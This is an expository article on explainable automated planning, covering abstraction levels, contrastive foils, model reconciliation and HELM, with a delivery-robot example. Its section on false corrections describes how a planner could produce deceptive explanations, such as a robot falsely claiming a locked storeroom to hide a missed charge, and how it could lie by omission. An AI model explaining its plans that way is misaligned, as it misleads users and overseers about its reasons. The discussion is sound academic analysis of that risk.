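# Levels of abstraction in explaining automated plans and robot behavior

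## What it means to explain a plan at a level of abstraction

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions before a machine carries any of them out. An engineer describes the situation, the possible actions and the goal in a formal language, and the program, called a planner, searches for a sequence that gets from the situation to the goal. The resulting plan is often hard for an outsider to follow. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes an electricity network where the planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, for no visible reason. It did this early because the load would be so high by the evening peak that the network would have no room left for the change.

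An operator who asks about that transformer could get a true answer in terms of amperes, switching actions, or keeping the lights on in the evening. These answers differ in their level of abstraction, meaning how many facts they leave out, how many steps they combine, and how general their words are.

Two older lines of research, on explanation and on abstraction, are relevant to choosing among such answers. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues trace work on explanation back to expert systems, programs that gave advice using a specialist's knowledge written as rules. They say the planning work that followed mostly helped experts with debugging, by showing how the algorithm had arrived at its output rather than explaining to ordinary users why the output made sense. Planning researchers took up abstraction to make planners faster. In *Planning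 in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces*, Sacerdoti (1974) presented ABSTRIPS, a planner that started with a coarse version of a problem and added detail level by level.

Interest in explanation revived in the 2010s. In 2017, Fox and colleagues set out "explainable planning" as a research programme. The same year, Miller (2017) drew on a survey of more than 250 publications about how people explain things to each other in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Two of his findings recur in later planning work. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect to hear one or two causes, rarely the complete set.

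### A planning model and a delivery robot

A planning model is the formal description that a planner searches. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) builds it from facts, actions, an initial state and a goal. A fact is a statement that is true or false, and a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the machine can carry it out, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. If $s$ is the current state, $e^+$ the facts the action makes true and $e^-$ the facts it makes false, the next state is $(s \cup e^+) \setminus e^-$. A plan is a sequence of actions. It solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the final state contains the goal.

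Such a model usually contains no hints about which action to prefer. Fox and colleagues quote the planning researcher McDermott's maxim that models should contain "axioms, not advice". They think this makes planning well suited to explanation, because a person can understand the model without understanding the planner.

In an invented example, a delivery robot stands in the lobby of an office building. A charging dock is down one corridor, and a storeroom containing a parcel is down another. The goal is to have the parcel on board. The robot can drive on a weak battery, but its lifting arm works only at 24.0 volts or more, and the battery is at 23.1. The model represents the voltage with a single fact, "battery charged", which is true at 24.0 volts or more.

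| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from one place to another | robot at the first place | robot at the second place | robot at the first place | 2 min between lobby and dock, otherwise 3 |
| Recharge | robot at dock | battery charged | nothing | 20 min |
| Pick up parcel | robot in storeroom, parcel in storeroom, battery charged | parcel on board | parcel in storeroom | 1 min |

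The planner returns a four-step plan that takes 26 minutes: drive to the dock, recharge, drive to the storeroom, pick up the parcel.

### Foils and contrastive questions

A user sees the robot turn towards the dock and asks why it did not go straight to the storeroom. Her question has the form "why P and not Q?", and an answer to it is a contrastive explanation. The course of action she expected (Q) is the foil. Miller takes this term from the philosopher Lipton, who contrasts it with the fact (P), what actually happened. In the planning model, "fact" keeps its other meaning, a true-or-false statement about the state.

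The foil is often unspoken. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The reply "because she was hot" is a good answer for a listener who expected her to leave the door closed, but not for one who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. Fox and colleagues find the same ambiguity in questions about plans. "Why did you do that?" can be meant literally when the plan is so long that the user cannot see which later action depends on this one. With a short plan, it more likely means "I would have done something else".

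Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that a foil lies behind every why-question, because a curious person may want a plain account of how something came about, with no alternative in mind. A trainee reading a robot's plan to learn the job would be such a person. But people seem to question a plan mostly when it surprises them, which implies that they expected something else. The harder problem is for the machine to find out what they expected, and Miller concedes that asking them may not always be feasible.

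Even a stated foil can be ambiguous. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes explicit foils from partial ones, which name only a feature, such as one action, and so stand for every plan with that feature. If the delivery-robot user has the complete plan "drive to the storeroom, pick up the parcel" in mind, her plan fails because the arm will not lift. If she only means that the robot should start by driving to the storeroom, some plans that begin that way work.

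Fox and colleagues propose testing this kind of suggestion by carrying out the plan up to the disputed point, inserting the user's action, and planning again from there. They warn that the planner may undo the inserted action, and something close to that happens here. The robot would have to drive from the storeroom back to the dock, recharge and return, for a total of 30 minutes. So the right answer to her question is "that would not work" on one reading and "that would take four minutes longer" on the other.

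### The same question at three levels

Suppose she did mean the complete plan. Here are three answers, all true:

- "The battery is at 23.1 volts and the lifting arm needs 24.0."
- "The robot has to recharge before it can pick anything up, and the direct route has no recharging step."
- "Going straight there would have left you without the parcel."

These give the voltage threshold, the individual actions and the goal. A technician who suspects a worn battery would want the voltage. Someone waiting for the parcel probably wants the goal, although she may well then ask what would have gone wrong.

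A contrastive explanation needs a difference between the two plans at whatever level it uses, which is easy to get wrong at the goal level. "The robot recharged in order to get the parcel" doesn't explain why the robot's plan was chosen over the foil, because the user's own plan was also meant to get the parcel. Fox and colleagues make the general point that "because it got me closer to the goal" is no answer to "why did you do that?" The third answer above avoids this problem by mentioning the foil's failure.

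An explanation can also be too detailed to suit its user. Many planners choose actions by a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, computed from a simplified version of the problem. Fox and colleagues consider heuristics the wrong vocabulary for a user, even when they describe exactly what the planner did. Miller similarly distinguishes explanation from causal attribution, which extracts a chain of causes and displays it. In his view, a lay user cannot be expected to interpret such a chain, however well a designer presents it.

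### Removing facts, grouping steps, changing words

Researchers use the word abstraction for several operations, and three of them matter for explaining plans.

State abstraction simplifies a planning model by removing facts from it. Sreedharan and colleagues delete the chosen facts from the initial state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. If an engineer deletes "battery charged" from the delivery robot's model, picking up the parcel requires only that the robot and parcel are both in the storeroom. Recharging is still an available action, but it has no effect. This fairly represents how the robot looks to someone who has never thought about its battery. They see it drive to a corner, stand there for 20 minutes and then go to work.

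Grouping steps shortens the sequence but keeps all the facts. "Drive to the dock" and "recharge" become one step, "get ready", and the remaining two actions become "fetch the parcel". The description still includes the battery, because "get ready" makes "battery charged" true. Task hierarchies, in which a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones, already contain such groups.

Changing the vocabulary of an explanation keeps the same facts and steps but describes them in other words. "The battery is at 23.1 volts" can become "the battery is low". The planning model already depends on a choice like this, because someone turned a continuous voltage into a yes-or-no fact before the planner started. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) compares the task to a physician explaining a diagnosis to a patient in one way and to colleagues in more technical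 terms. It adds that systems that learn from data often form internal representations that don't translate directly into human words. The problem is milder with a hand-written planning model, because a person chose the names.

A single narration can mix all three, so the verbalization space, a scheme for narrating what a robot did, treats vocabulary and amount of detail as separate settings. The older planning literature uses these operations to make search more efficient. Knoblock (1993), in *Hierarchical problem solving*, sorts the abstractions in problem solvers into abstract problem spaces, abstract operators and macro problem spaces, and judges them by how much they reduce search. An abstraction that is good for search may not be one that a user would recognize.

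### Shorter answers and selected causes

More abstract explanations are often shorter, but not always. "23.1 volts; arm needs 24.0" is a very short answer at the most detailed level, while "if the robot had gone directly to the storeroom as you suggested, it would not have been able to bring you the parcel you asked for" is a long one at the level of goals.

Sreedharan and colleagues found the same gap in a formal system. They measured an explanation's size by its number of predicates (templates for facts, such as "robot at some place") and also counted the separate changes it makes to the user's model. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, refuting a single foil took one predicate but about 51 changes on average. In their rover problems, one predicate was also enough, but it brought fewer than four changes. When they compared abstract with fully detailed explanations in a Sokoban game,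 the players with abstract explanations also had less to read, so their faster times could be due to the simpler model, the shorter text or both.

Selection is the choice of some causes out of many, and it can happen without any change of level. The robot's battery was low because nobody docked it overnight, because the morning round was long, and because batteries lose charge. These causes are about equally detailed, and which one to mention depends largely on the foil. If the user asks why the robot recharged this morning but not yesterday, the answer is the missed overnight charge. If she asks why this robot recharged and the one next to it did not, the answer may be the long round. Miller, following Lipton, gives the example of an image classifier that labels a picture as a beetle and not a spider. Mentioning the six legs is enough to explain why it chose one label over the other, and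 the explanation can leave out the wings and eyes.

Sreedharan and colleagues conflate selection and abstraction in their opening example, in which a Mars rover returns to base before observing a sandstorm. A mission operator might be told that the rover must first drop off its samples, and an engineer that its motors need recalibrating every 20 miles. The researchers present this as fitting the level of detail to the listener. The engineer's explanation is more technical, but it also cites a different cause. A less detailed explanation citing the engineer's cause would be something like "the rover needs maintenance before it goes on".

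### What a failure in the simpler model proves

Every plan that works in the full model also works in a model simplified by removing facts. Several explanation methods rely on this property, which Sreedharan and colleagues prove for the deletion procedure described above. If $X$ is the set of removed facts, the simplified state at the start of the plan is the full state minus $X$. When an action's preconditions hold in the full state, whatever remains of them after the deletion holds in the simplified state, so the action is possible there too. Its remaining effects change the simplified state in the same way, so the two states still differ only by $X$. This is true after every step, so when the full state contains the goal at the end of the plan, the simplified state contains what is left of the goal.

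The contrapositive of this property is useful for explanation, because a foil that fails in the simplified model cannot work in the full one. Suppose a second user thinks that couriers leave parcels at the dock, and asks why the robot did not drive there, recharge and pick up the parcel. This plan fails in the model without the battery, because the robot must be in the storeroom to pick up the parcel. Adding details about the battery would not make the plan work, so the robot can refute the suggestion without mentioning them.

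A plan that succeeds in a simplified model can still fail in the full model. "Drive to the storeroom, pick up the parcel" succeeds in the model without the battery but fails in the full model, where the arm needs 24.0 volts. An explanation system that checked this foil only in the simplified model would wrongly tell the first user that she was right.

The guarantee holds for fact removal but does not automatically hold for the other kinds of abstraction. If a grouped description has only the steps "get ready" and "fetch the parcel", it cannot express the 30-minute plan that visits the storeroom first, even though the robot could carry out that plan. The plan's absence from the description therefore doesn't show that it is impossible. Coarser words keep the guarantee only if the coarse model permits an action whenever at least one detailed situation covered by the same word would permit it.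 For example, if "low" covers everything from 22 to 24.5 volts, the coarse model has to permit picking up on a low battery, because the robot can pick up at 24.2 volts. The guarantee also applies only to the robot's own model. If an engineer set the arm's threshold too high, the direct route might work in the building even though the full model rules it out.

A similar rule applies to costs under a similar condition. Sreedharan and colleagues give each action in the simplified model the lowest cost it has in any of the detailed situations that the simplification merges. A foil's cost in the simplified model is therefore a lower bound on its true cost. If this bound exceeds the true cost of the robot's plan, the foil will still cost more than the plan after detail is added.

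Planning researchers studied these properties well before anyone used them for explanation. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* credits Sacerdoti's program as the first to construct its abstraction hierarchies automatically, but finds that its method implicitly assumes the preconditions it sets aside as details are independent of one another. When they are not, the abstraction can make the planner slower. Yang, Tenenberg and Woods, in *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, showed that in their planner AbTweak a solution at the lowest level implies a structurally similar one at the highest, an early form of the one-way guarantee. They used this guarantee to discard parts of the search without losing solutions. Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically generating abstractions for planning*, built hierarchies by dropping facts so that filling in the detail never changes the structure of the abstract solution.

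A guarantee in the opposite direction also holds for some hierarchies. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, describe hierarchies in which, if the full problem has any solution, a planner can refine every abstract solution into a detailed one without going back to a coarser level. They give conditions that a program can check quickly. This guarantee is of limited help to the user, though, because refining an abstract solution can mean adding steps to it, and she asked about her two steps with nothing added.

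When a foil like hers still works in the simplified model, the robot has to restore a fact that the model leaves out. Sreedharan and colleagues call this concretization. For "battery charged", the robot tells her that the battery is not currently charged, that picking up the parcel requires it to be, and that recharging at the dock charges it. Once she adds this to her model of the task, her plan fails there too, and she can see the purpose of the 20 minutes at the dock. Model reconciliation, the general method of explaining a plan by changing the user's model, also covers users who are mistaken about the task, not just those missing a fact.

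## Explaining a plan by correcting the user's model of the task

A third user of the delivery robot knows that its arm needs a charged battery, but believes that somebody docked the robot overnight. She thinks the robot could drive straight to the storeroom and have the parcel in 4 minutes, so the 26-minute plan looks absurd to her. Her model of the task already includes "battery charged", but the value is set to true when it should be false. Correcting that value is enough for her to make sense of the plan.

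Chakraborti and colleagues made the case for model reconciliation in 2017, and much of the later work relaxes the assumptions they started from.

### The argument for changing the user's model

A person judges a plan by comparing it with the other plans she can think of, using her own beliefs about the situation, the actions and the goal. If her beliefs matched the planner's and she could reason as well as the planner, she would see that no better plan exists. Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that the plan would then need no explanation.

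But the user's beliefs often differ from the planner's model. She may not know the real goal or the current state, or she may have a different idea of what the actions require and do. The optimal plan in the planner's model can then look wasteful to her, or seem not to work at all. An explanation only in terms of the planner's model, which the 2017 paper calls a "soliloquy", can fail to address the belief that caused her confusion.

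The planner could instead switch to a plan that looks good in her model, which researchers call explicable planning. Such a plan may be worse than the original, and the robot may not be able to carry it out. For the user above, the explicable plan is to drive straight to the storeroom, where the arm won't lift. The remaining option is to keep the original plan and change her model until the plan is optimal in it, meaning that her model contains no better plan.

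Optimality is a strong requirement that comes from the contrastive view of explanation. A user who asks "why this plan?" without naming a foil could have any other plan in mind, and an optimal plan is at least as good as all of them. Showing that the plan works would not be enough here, because it already works in her model but wastes 22 minutes.

### The formal problem

Let $M^R$ be the robot's planning model and $M^H$ the user's. $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and $C^*_M$ is the cost of the cheapest plan in $M$. A model reconciliation problem consists of the two models and a plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal for the robot, so $C(\pi^*, M^R) = C^*_{M^R}$. An explanation is a set of changes that turns $M^H$ into a new model $\widehat{M}$ in which the plan is closer to optimal:

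$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) - C^*_{\widehat{M}} < C(\pi^*, M^H) - C^*_{M^H}$$

The explanation is complete if the left-hand side is zero. For the user above, the gap is 26 − 4 = 22 minutes before the correction and 26 − 26 = 0 after it. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues make completeness part of the definition of an explanation.

To count changes, Chakraborti and colleagues rewrite each model as a set of elementary statements. Each statement specifies a fact in the initial state or goal, a precondition or effect of an action, or an action's cost. Each change adds or deletes one statement and must bring the user's model closer to the robot's, so the robot never tells the user anything its own model contradicts.

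### A robot that has to crouch

The 2017 paper's main example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, which has to carry a block to another location. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. The user expects the same plan without the tucking. She is unaware of three things:

- **A:** Moving requires a tucked arm.
- **B:** Moving requires a lowered torso.
- **C:** Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

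She does know that the robot has a separate "crouch" action, which lowers its torso. The following cases show the result for each possible state of her knowledge, assuming every action has the same cost.

| What she has learned | Cheapest way to get the block moved, in her model | The robot's plan, in her model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | pick up, move, put down | one step too long |
| A | pick up, tuck, move, put down | optimal |
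| B | pick up, crouch, move, put down | fails |
| C | pick up, move, put down | one step too long |
| A and B | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | fails |
| A and C | pick up, tuck, move, put down | optimal |
| B and C | pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | optimal, but tied |
| A, B and C | pick up, tuck, move, put down | optimal |

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish four kinds of explanation. A model patch explanation gives every difference between the models, which here are A, B and C. A plan patch explanation gives only the differences that concern actions in the plan. Here that is also all three, because the robot both tucks and moves. In other cases a plan patch can be incomplete, because a mistaken belief about an action outside the plan may still make another plan look better.

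A minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that makes the plan optimal in the user's model. Here it is A alone. But suppose the user later reads in the manual that the robot has to lower its torso before moving (B). She doesn't know that tucking also lowers the torso, so she thinks the robot should tuck and then crouch. Although everything she has learned is true, the plan no longer makes sense to her.

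A minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that still holds whatever else the user learns about the robot's model. The paper gives the example of B and C, after which the plan remains optimal even if the user later learns A. The table shows that A and C also meet this definition, and the paper notes that minimally monotonic explanations need not be unique. A and C seems better for the user, though, because someone told only B and C will think that crouching would have worked just as well, and may ask why the robot tucked its arm.

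The paper compares these explanations on completeness, monotonicity, conciseness (how little the user has to take in) and computability (how easily the planner can find them). A model patch is complete, monotonic and easy to compute, but it can be very long. The two minimal kinds are shorter, but the planner has to search for them.

### Searching for the shortest correction

To find a minimally complete explanation, the algorithm starts from the user's model and tries single changes, then pairs, and so on. After each change it checks whether the robot's plan is now optimal, which usually requires solving a whole planning problem. It stops at the first success. For Fetch, this happens after one change.

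The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from the robot's model and looking for the largest set of facts that the robot can safely omit. In the Fetch example, the robot can omit only one fact, either A or B. Omitting both makes the plan look one step too long, and omitting C makes it fail. Once an omission causes either problem, the algorithm can skip every larger omission that includes it. In BlocksWorld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks, this reduced the search from 1,024 possible models to between 32 and 128.

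Chakraborti and colleagues tested the algorithms by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the user's model. With ten differences between the models, minimally complete explanations contained two or three changes in BlocksWorld and one or two in a problem about planetary rovers. In a package-delivery problem with five differences, they contained four or five, so they left out little or nothing. Monotonic explanations were no longer than minimally complete ones in the rover and delivery problems, but had one to three more changes in BlocksWorld.

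Computing time was a bigger problem. In one BlocksWorld problem, the search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds when the models had three differences and almost two hours when they had ten. A faster approximation replaces the optimality check with simpler tests, such as whether the plan works and whether each action contributes to it, but it doesn't guarantee a complete explanation. On two delivery problems, it returned three changes when a complete explanation needed five.

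The search also treats all changes as equally important unless a designer gives them different weights, which may be justified. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues cite work by Zahedi and colleagues in which users valued some explanations more than others that were equivalent in theory.

### Model reconciliation in logic

The same idea applies outside planning. Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2020), in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning*, replace the two planning models with two knowledge bases, which are sets of logical formulas. Some conclusion follows from the agent's knowledge base $KB_a$ but not from the user's, $KB_h$. An explanation is a set of formulas $\epsilon$ from $KB_a$ that makes the conclusion follow for the user too. If it contradicts her beliefs, she also has to drop some of them, a set $\gamma$:

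$$\widehat{KB}_h = (KB_h \cup \epsilon) \setminus \gamma$$

A user who thinks the delivery robot's battery is charged has to drop that belief before she can accept the correction. Abduction, an older form of logical explanation, does not include this step. It searches for a hypothesis that would support the conclusion and is consistent with a single knowledge base, so it can add facts she doesn't know but cannot remove her false beliefs.

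To handle plans, Vasileiou and colleagues write formulas for the facts and actions at each time step. This lets them treat "this plan reaches the goal" and "no shorter plan does" as separate conclusions, and they suggest that the first may be enough when the user doesn't much care about optimality. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all. Hybrid systems combine discrete actions with continuously changing quantities, such as the voltage of a draining battery, and optimal planning for them is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. A robot in such a system could not always check whether an explanation is complete.

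A second logic-based method aims to find short explanations faster. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2021), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, illustrate it with a small abstract example, which one can translate into a story about the delivery robot. The robot wants to convince a user that a parcel is in the storeroom. It knows five things:

1. The parcel is either in the storeroom or at the dock.
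2. A parcel at the dock would turn on a light.
3. The light is off.
4. A parcel at the dock would have an entry in the log.
5. The log has no entry.

The user knows only that the light is off. The method looks for sets of the other statements whose removal would stop the conclusion from following. Removing statement 1 does this, as does removing 2 and 4 together, or 2 and 5. A successful explanation must include at least one statement from each set. If it missed a set, removing that set would leave the whole explanation in place, yet the conclusion would no longer follow. The smallest choice is statements 1 and 2, which logicians call a minimum hitting set because it "hits" every set on the list.

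The algorithm finds these sets as it runs. It proposes the smallest explanation that hits the sets found so far, then checks whether the conclusion now follows for the user. Each failure gives it a new set. Vasileiou and colleagues report that it clearly outperforms the 2017 algorithm when explanations are long or the two models differ a lot. But even deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, and most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than those in NP.

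### The search-and-rescue study

Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation with people in a mock search-and-rescue task. A robot is inside a damaged building, and a commander outside has a map from before the disaster. Rubble has blocked some routes and collapsed walls have opened others, so the robot's map differs from the commander's. Their models are otherwise the same.

In the first experiment, participants took the robot's role. For each of 12 plans, they saw the correct map and a teammate's inaccurate one, and marked the map changes that would convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. Twelve participants received no further instructions, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The researchers asked another ten to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can therefore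 produce minimally complete explanations, but contrary to the researchers' prediction, they didn't do so by default.

The fact that participants explained plans through model differences at all is less informative, because the instructions told them to annotate the map. Participants were also more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the plan's cost with that of a particular alternative. Others left out facts that the teammate could infer by watching. For example, a teammate who sees the robot drive through a corridor that was supposedly full of rubble can infer that the corridor is clear.

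In the second experiment, 27 participants took the commander's role and judged whether each of 12 plans was optimal or only workable. They could ask for an explanation, which came as changes to their map, or skip the plan. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 each time they requested an explanation. The researchers also threatened to take away 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans were impossible. A good score could double the $10 payment.

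Participants who asked for an explanation usually then classified the plan correctly. This is limited evidence that they understood the explanation, because after a complete explanation the right answer was always "optimal", so someone who trusted the robot would have done as well as someone who followed the reasoning. The reported accuracy also covers only people who asked for an explanation, and no comparison group judged the same plans without one. The plan patch explanations were a better test, because on four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers) they did not prove that the plan was optimal, and participants generally recognized this.

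The study's results on when people ask for explanations fit the theory less well. Under the theory, a user should ask exactly when the plan is suboptimal on her own map. Participants asked about a third of the time when the plan was optimal on their map, and in about 40% of the cases where it was suboptimal, they did not ask. The researchers attribute the unnecessary requests to risk-averse behavior encouraged by their scoring, and the missing ones mostly to the limits of human inference. The 5-point deduction may also have discouraged some people from asking.

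### Users who reason less well than planners

This second result is a problem for the 2017 argument, which assumes that a user with the right model can work out the optimal plan herself. If she can't, a complete explanation may not convince her, and she may not be surprised by a bad plan. The 2020 survey calls compensating for this limit in her reasoning "inference reconciliation" and treats it as separate from correcting her beliefs.

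One remedy is to stop comparing the plan with every possible alternative. If the user names the set of foils $\widehat{\Pi}$ that she has in mind, the explanation only has to ensure that

$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) \le C(\pi', \widehat{M}) \quad \text{for every } \pi' \in \widehat{\Pi}$$

If the user proposes an alternative plan, called a foil, the explanation can be shorter, and the robot can walk her through the foil to show where it fails or is less efficient. She may then suggest another foil, so the explanation can take several rounds. Other methods simplify the model with state abstraction, or replan with the user's suggestion as a constraint and show her the result.

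Sreedharan and colleagues say these remedies mostly come from intuitions about what makes problems easier for computers. A systematic approach would have to predict how much reasoning an explanation demands of a person, and they think researchers are still far from modeling this accurately.

### When the robot doesn't know the user's model

Chakraborti and colleagues also assumed in 2017 that the robot has the user's model, written in the same formal language as its own. This is reasonable in the search-and-rescue task, where the robot and the user start from the same building plan, but much less so when the user is a visitor who has just encountered a delivery robot.

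If the robot is unsure about only a few of the user's beliefs, it can look for an explanation that works whatever those beliefs are. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a conformant explanation. In one of their examples, the robot is unsure about four of the commander's beliefs, which gives $2^4 = 16$ possible models. The robot needs to check only two of them. In the easiest model, every uncertain belief is set to make the task easier, and in the hardest, every one is set the other way. A plan that works in the hardest model works in all 16. If no better plan exists in the easiest model, none exists in the others, because any plan that is possible in them is also possible in the easiest.

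Three corrections make the delivery robot's plan optimal in all 16 possible models, but the commander already knew one of them. In a conditional explanation, the robot avoids telling her what she already knows by asking first. It could ask "did you know that the battery is low?" and say no more about the battery if she did. A single answer can rule out half of the possible models.

A robot that knows nothing about the user's model can learn from other people's reactions. Researchers tell people certain facts about the robot and ask whether each step of a plan makes sense. They train a program to predict the answers, and the robot then looks for the set of facts that is easiest to communicate and after which every step should make sense. This works only if the new user thinks much like the people who gave the answers. It also predicts what people will accept instead of checking whether the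 plan is optimal. Alternatively, the robot can assume that the user has a simplified version of the robot's model, which also covers a user who knows nothing about the task.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model to predict where the user's beliefs differ from the robot's. The paper argues that assuming a known user model is unrealistic in assistive robotics, because users would find it cumbersome to describe everything they believe to a robot. Instead, the language model receives the user's question and the robot's own representations, such as its database of objects. The robot can then explain a disagreement about where things are, whether or not it affects the plan's optimality. But without an explicit user model, the system cannot formally check that the explanation makes the plan optimal in the user's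 corrected model.

### Corrections that are false

All of these methods correct the user's model towards the robot's, which may itself be wrong. If the arm threshold is set too high, for instance, model reconciliation would persuade a user to give up her true belief that the direct route works. The 2017 paper allows that she may try to change the robot's model instead. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) builds on this possibility by separating what is true in the world from what anyone believes. In its account, the agent may have false or incomplete information, and the user can correct the agent's model or suggest actions for its plan.

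Only the rule that each change must agree with the robot's model prevents the same search from producing deliberate falsehoods. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a planner without this rule could deceive people. For example, the delivery robot could falsely claim that the storeroom door stays locked until the robot has spent 20 minutes at the dock. This would make its plan optimal in the user's model, as the truth would, but would hide that nobody charged the robot overnight. According to the 2020 survey, later work by Chakraborti and Kambhampati showed how to generate false explanations by relaxing the rule.

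Learned models of the user carry a similar risk, as the survey warns that they may lead to explanations that satisfy people without being true. The version in the book by Sreedharan and colleagues reduces this risk by taking all its messages from the robot's own model. But the user usually can't inspect that model, so she has to trust that the designer made the messages match it.

True statements can also mislead by what they leave out. If the Fetch user hears only that the robot must tuck its arm to move, she still believes that it can drive with its torso raised. Sreedharan and colleagues say that conditional explanations, which use her answers to decide what the robot can leave out, could count as lying by omission. They add that people also choose which reasons to give when they explain things to each other. A model patch explanation would avoid the problem by correcting every difference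 between her model and the robot's, but in a large task it could be too long to use.

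## Choosing the level of detail when the user's expertise is unknown

A robot doesn't know what a new user believes about its task, but it may know roughly what form her beliefs take. In *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) assume that the user has a simplified version of the robot's own model, with some facts missing. The robot can't tell in advance which facts are missing, but her question gives it a clue, because she presumably wouldn't suggest a plan that fails in her own model.

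The researchers call this method Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling, or HELM. Their 2021 paper on state abstractions is an extended version of the same work.

### The model lattice

A designer lists the facts that a user might be missing. Each combination of missing facts gives a different simplified model, so a list of $n$ facts allows up to $2^n$ models. HELM arranges these models in a lattice, a diagram in which moving up a link removes one fact and moving down puts it back. The robot's full model is at the bottom, and the most naive view of the task is at the top.

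Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the lattice with a Mars rover that has to take a rock sample. Sampling requires a battery level above 75%, and the rover's is lower, so it plans to drive to its lander, recharge, drive to the rock and take the sample. A naive observer asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock and take the sample. An engineer, who has thought about the battery, suggests driving straight to the rock and recharging from the solar cells before sampling. Her plan fails too, because the solar panels are not activated.

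The original example has five facts that a user might lack, but two of them are enough to show how the method works:

| Facts in the user's model | Naive observer's foil | Engineer's foil |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | works | works |
| Battery above 75% | fails | works |
| Solar panels activated | works | fails |
| Both | fails | fails |

The naive observer's foil works only in models without the battery fact, so she must be missing that fact. The rover tells her that its battery is below 75%, that sampling needs more than 75%, and that it can recharge at the lander. The engineer must be missing the fact about the solar panels, so the rover tells her that charging from the solar cells requires activated panels and that its panels are not activated.

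Let $F$ be the set of foils and $M^H$ the user's unknown model. A set of facts $E$ explains the foils if no foil in $F$ reaches the goal in $\gamma_E(M^H)$, the model produced by adding the facts in $E$ back to $M^H$.

The robot doesn't have to check this for every model the user might have. A foil that works in one model also works in every more abstract version of it, so the most abstract candidates are always at the top of the lattice. If restoring some facts makes the foil fail even there, restoring them makes it fail in the more detailed candidates too. In the five-fact lattice, seven models are compatible with the naive observer's foil, but the rover needs to consider only two. (A lattice can have more than one top model, for instance if the designer is sure that no user lacks all the facts at once.)

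Not knowing the user's exact model doesn't make the explanation longer. A fact that refutes her foil must be new to her, or she would have noticed the problem herself. The shortest explanation for the top models is therefore also the shortest for her. It will also continue to hold as she learns more true facts, because they can only rule out more plans. By contrast, the user of the Fetch robot could stop understanding its plan after reading something true in the manual.

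HELM resembles counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique for verifying software and hardware. A verification program checks a simplified model of a system for errors. If it finds one that could not occur in the real system, it adds detail to the model to rule that error out. In HELM, the user's foil takes the place of that error. Unlike HELM, a verification program starts from a known simplified model, and it usually puts less effort into minimizing the detail it adds.

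### Why one fact can refute a foil

When a foil fails in the full model, the robot can show why with one fact. Under the 2021 definitions, a plan fails either because an action's precondition doesn't hold or because part of the goal is unmet at the end. Each precondition concerns one fact, and its value at a given step depends only on its initial value and the earlier actions that change it, so the robot can leave out all the other facts. If the foil has several flaws, the robot needs to mention only one.

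This is no longer true if actions have conditional effects, which occur only in certain circumstances. Suppose the delivery robot's dock has lost power, and recharging there charges the battery only if the dock has power. A user who has watched the robot before, but never thought about batteries or power supplies, suggests its usual plan: drive to the dock, recharge, drive to the storeroom, pick up the parcel. To refute this plan, an explanation must tell her about both the battery and the power. If she learns only about the battery, recharging still works in her model, and if she learns only about the power, she doesn't know that anything depends on it. If power were a precondition of recharging, so that the robot couldn't carry out the action at all without it, telling her about the power would be enough.

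The 2018 paper mentions conditional effects but still claims that a group of facts can refute a foil only if at least one of them refutes it alone. Its preprint, *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018), has a related problem because an action with an unmet precondition does nothing and the plan continues, which in practice makes every effect conditional. In 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues counted a plan with an unmet precondition as a failure and defined actions without conditional effects, so the claim holds for that version.

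### Several foils and the set cover problem

HELM counts the changes that each fact makes to the user's model, and a fact that appears in many actions makes many changes. With a single foil, the robot can try each fact by itself and choose the one that refutes the foil with the fewest changes. Several foils are harder because a fact may refute only some of them. The robot then needs a group of facts that together refute every foil with the fewest total changes.

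This is the weighted set cover problem, in which the goal is to choose sets that together contain every item and have the lowest total weight. Here the items are the foils, and each fact corresponds to the set of foils it refutes.

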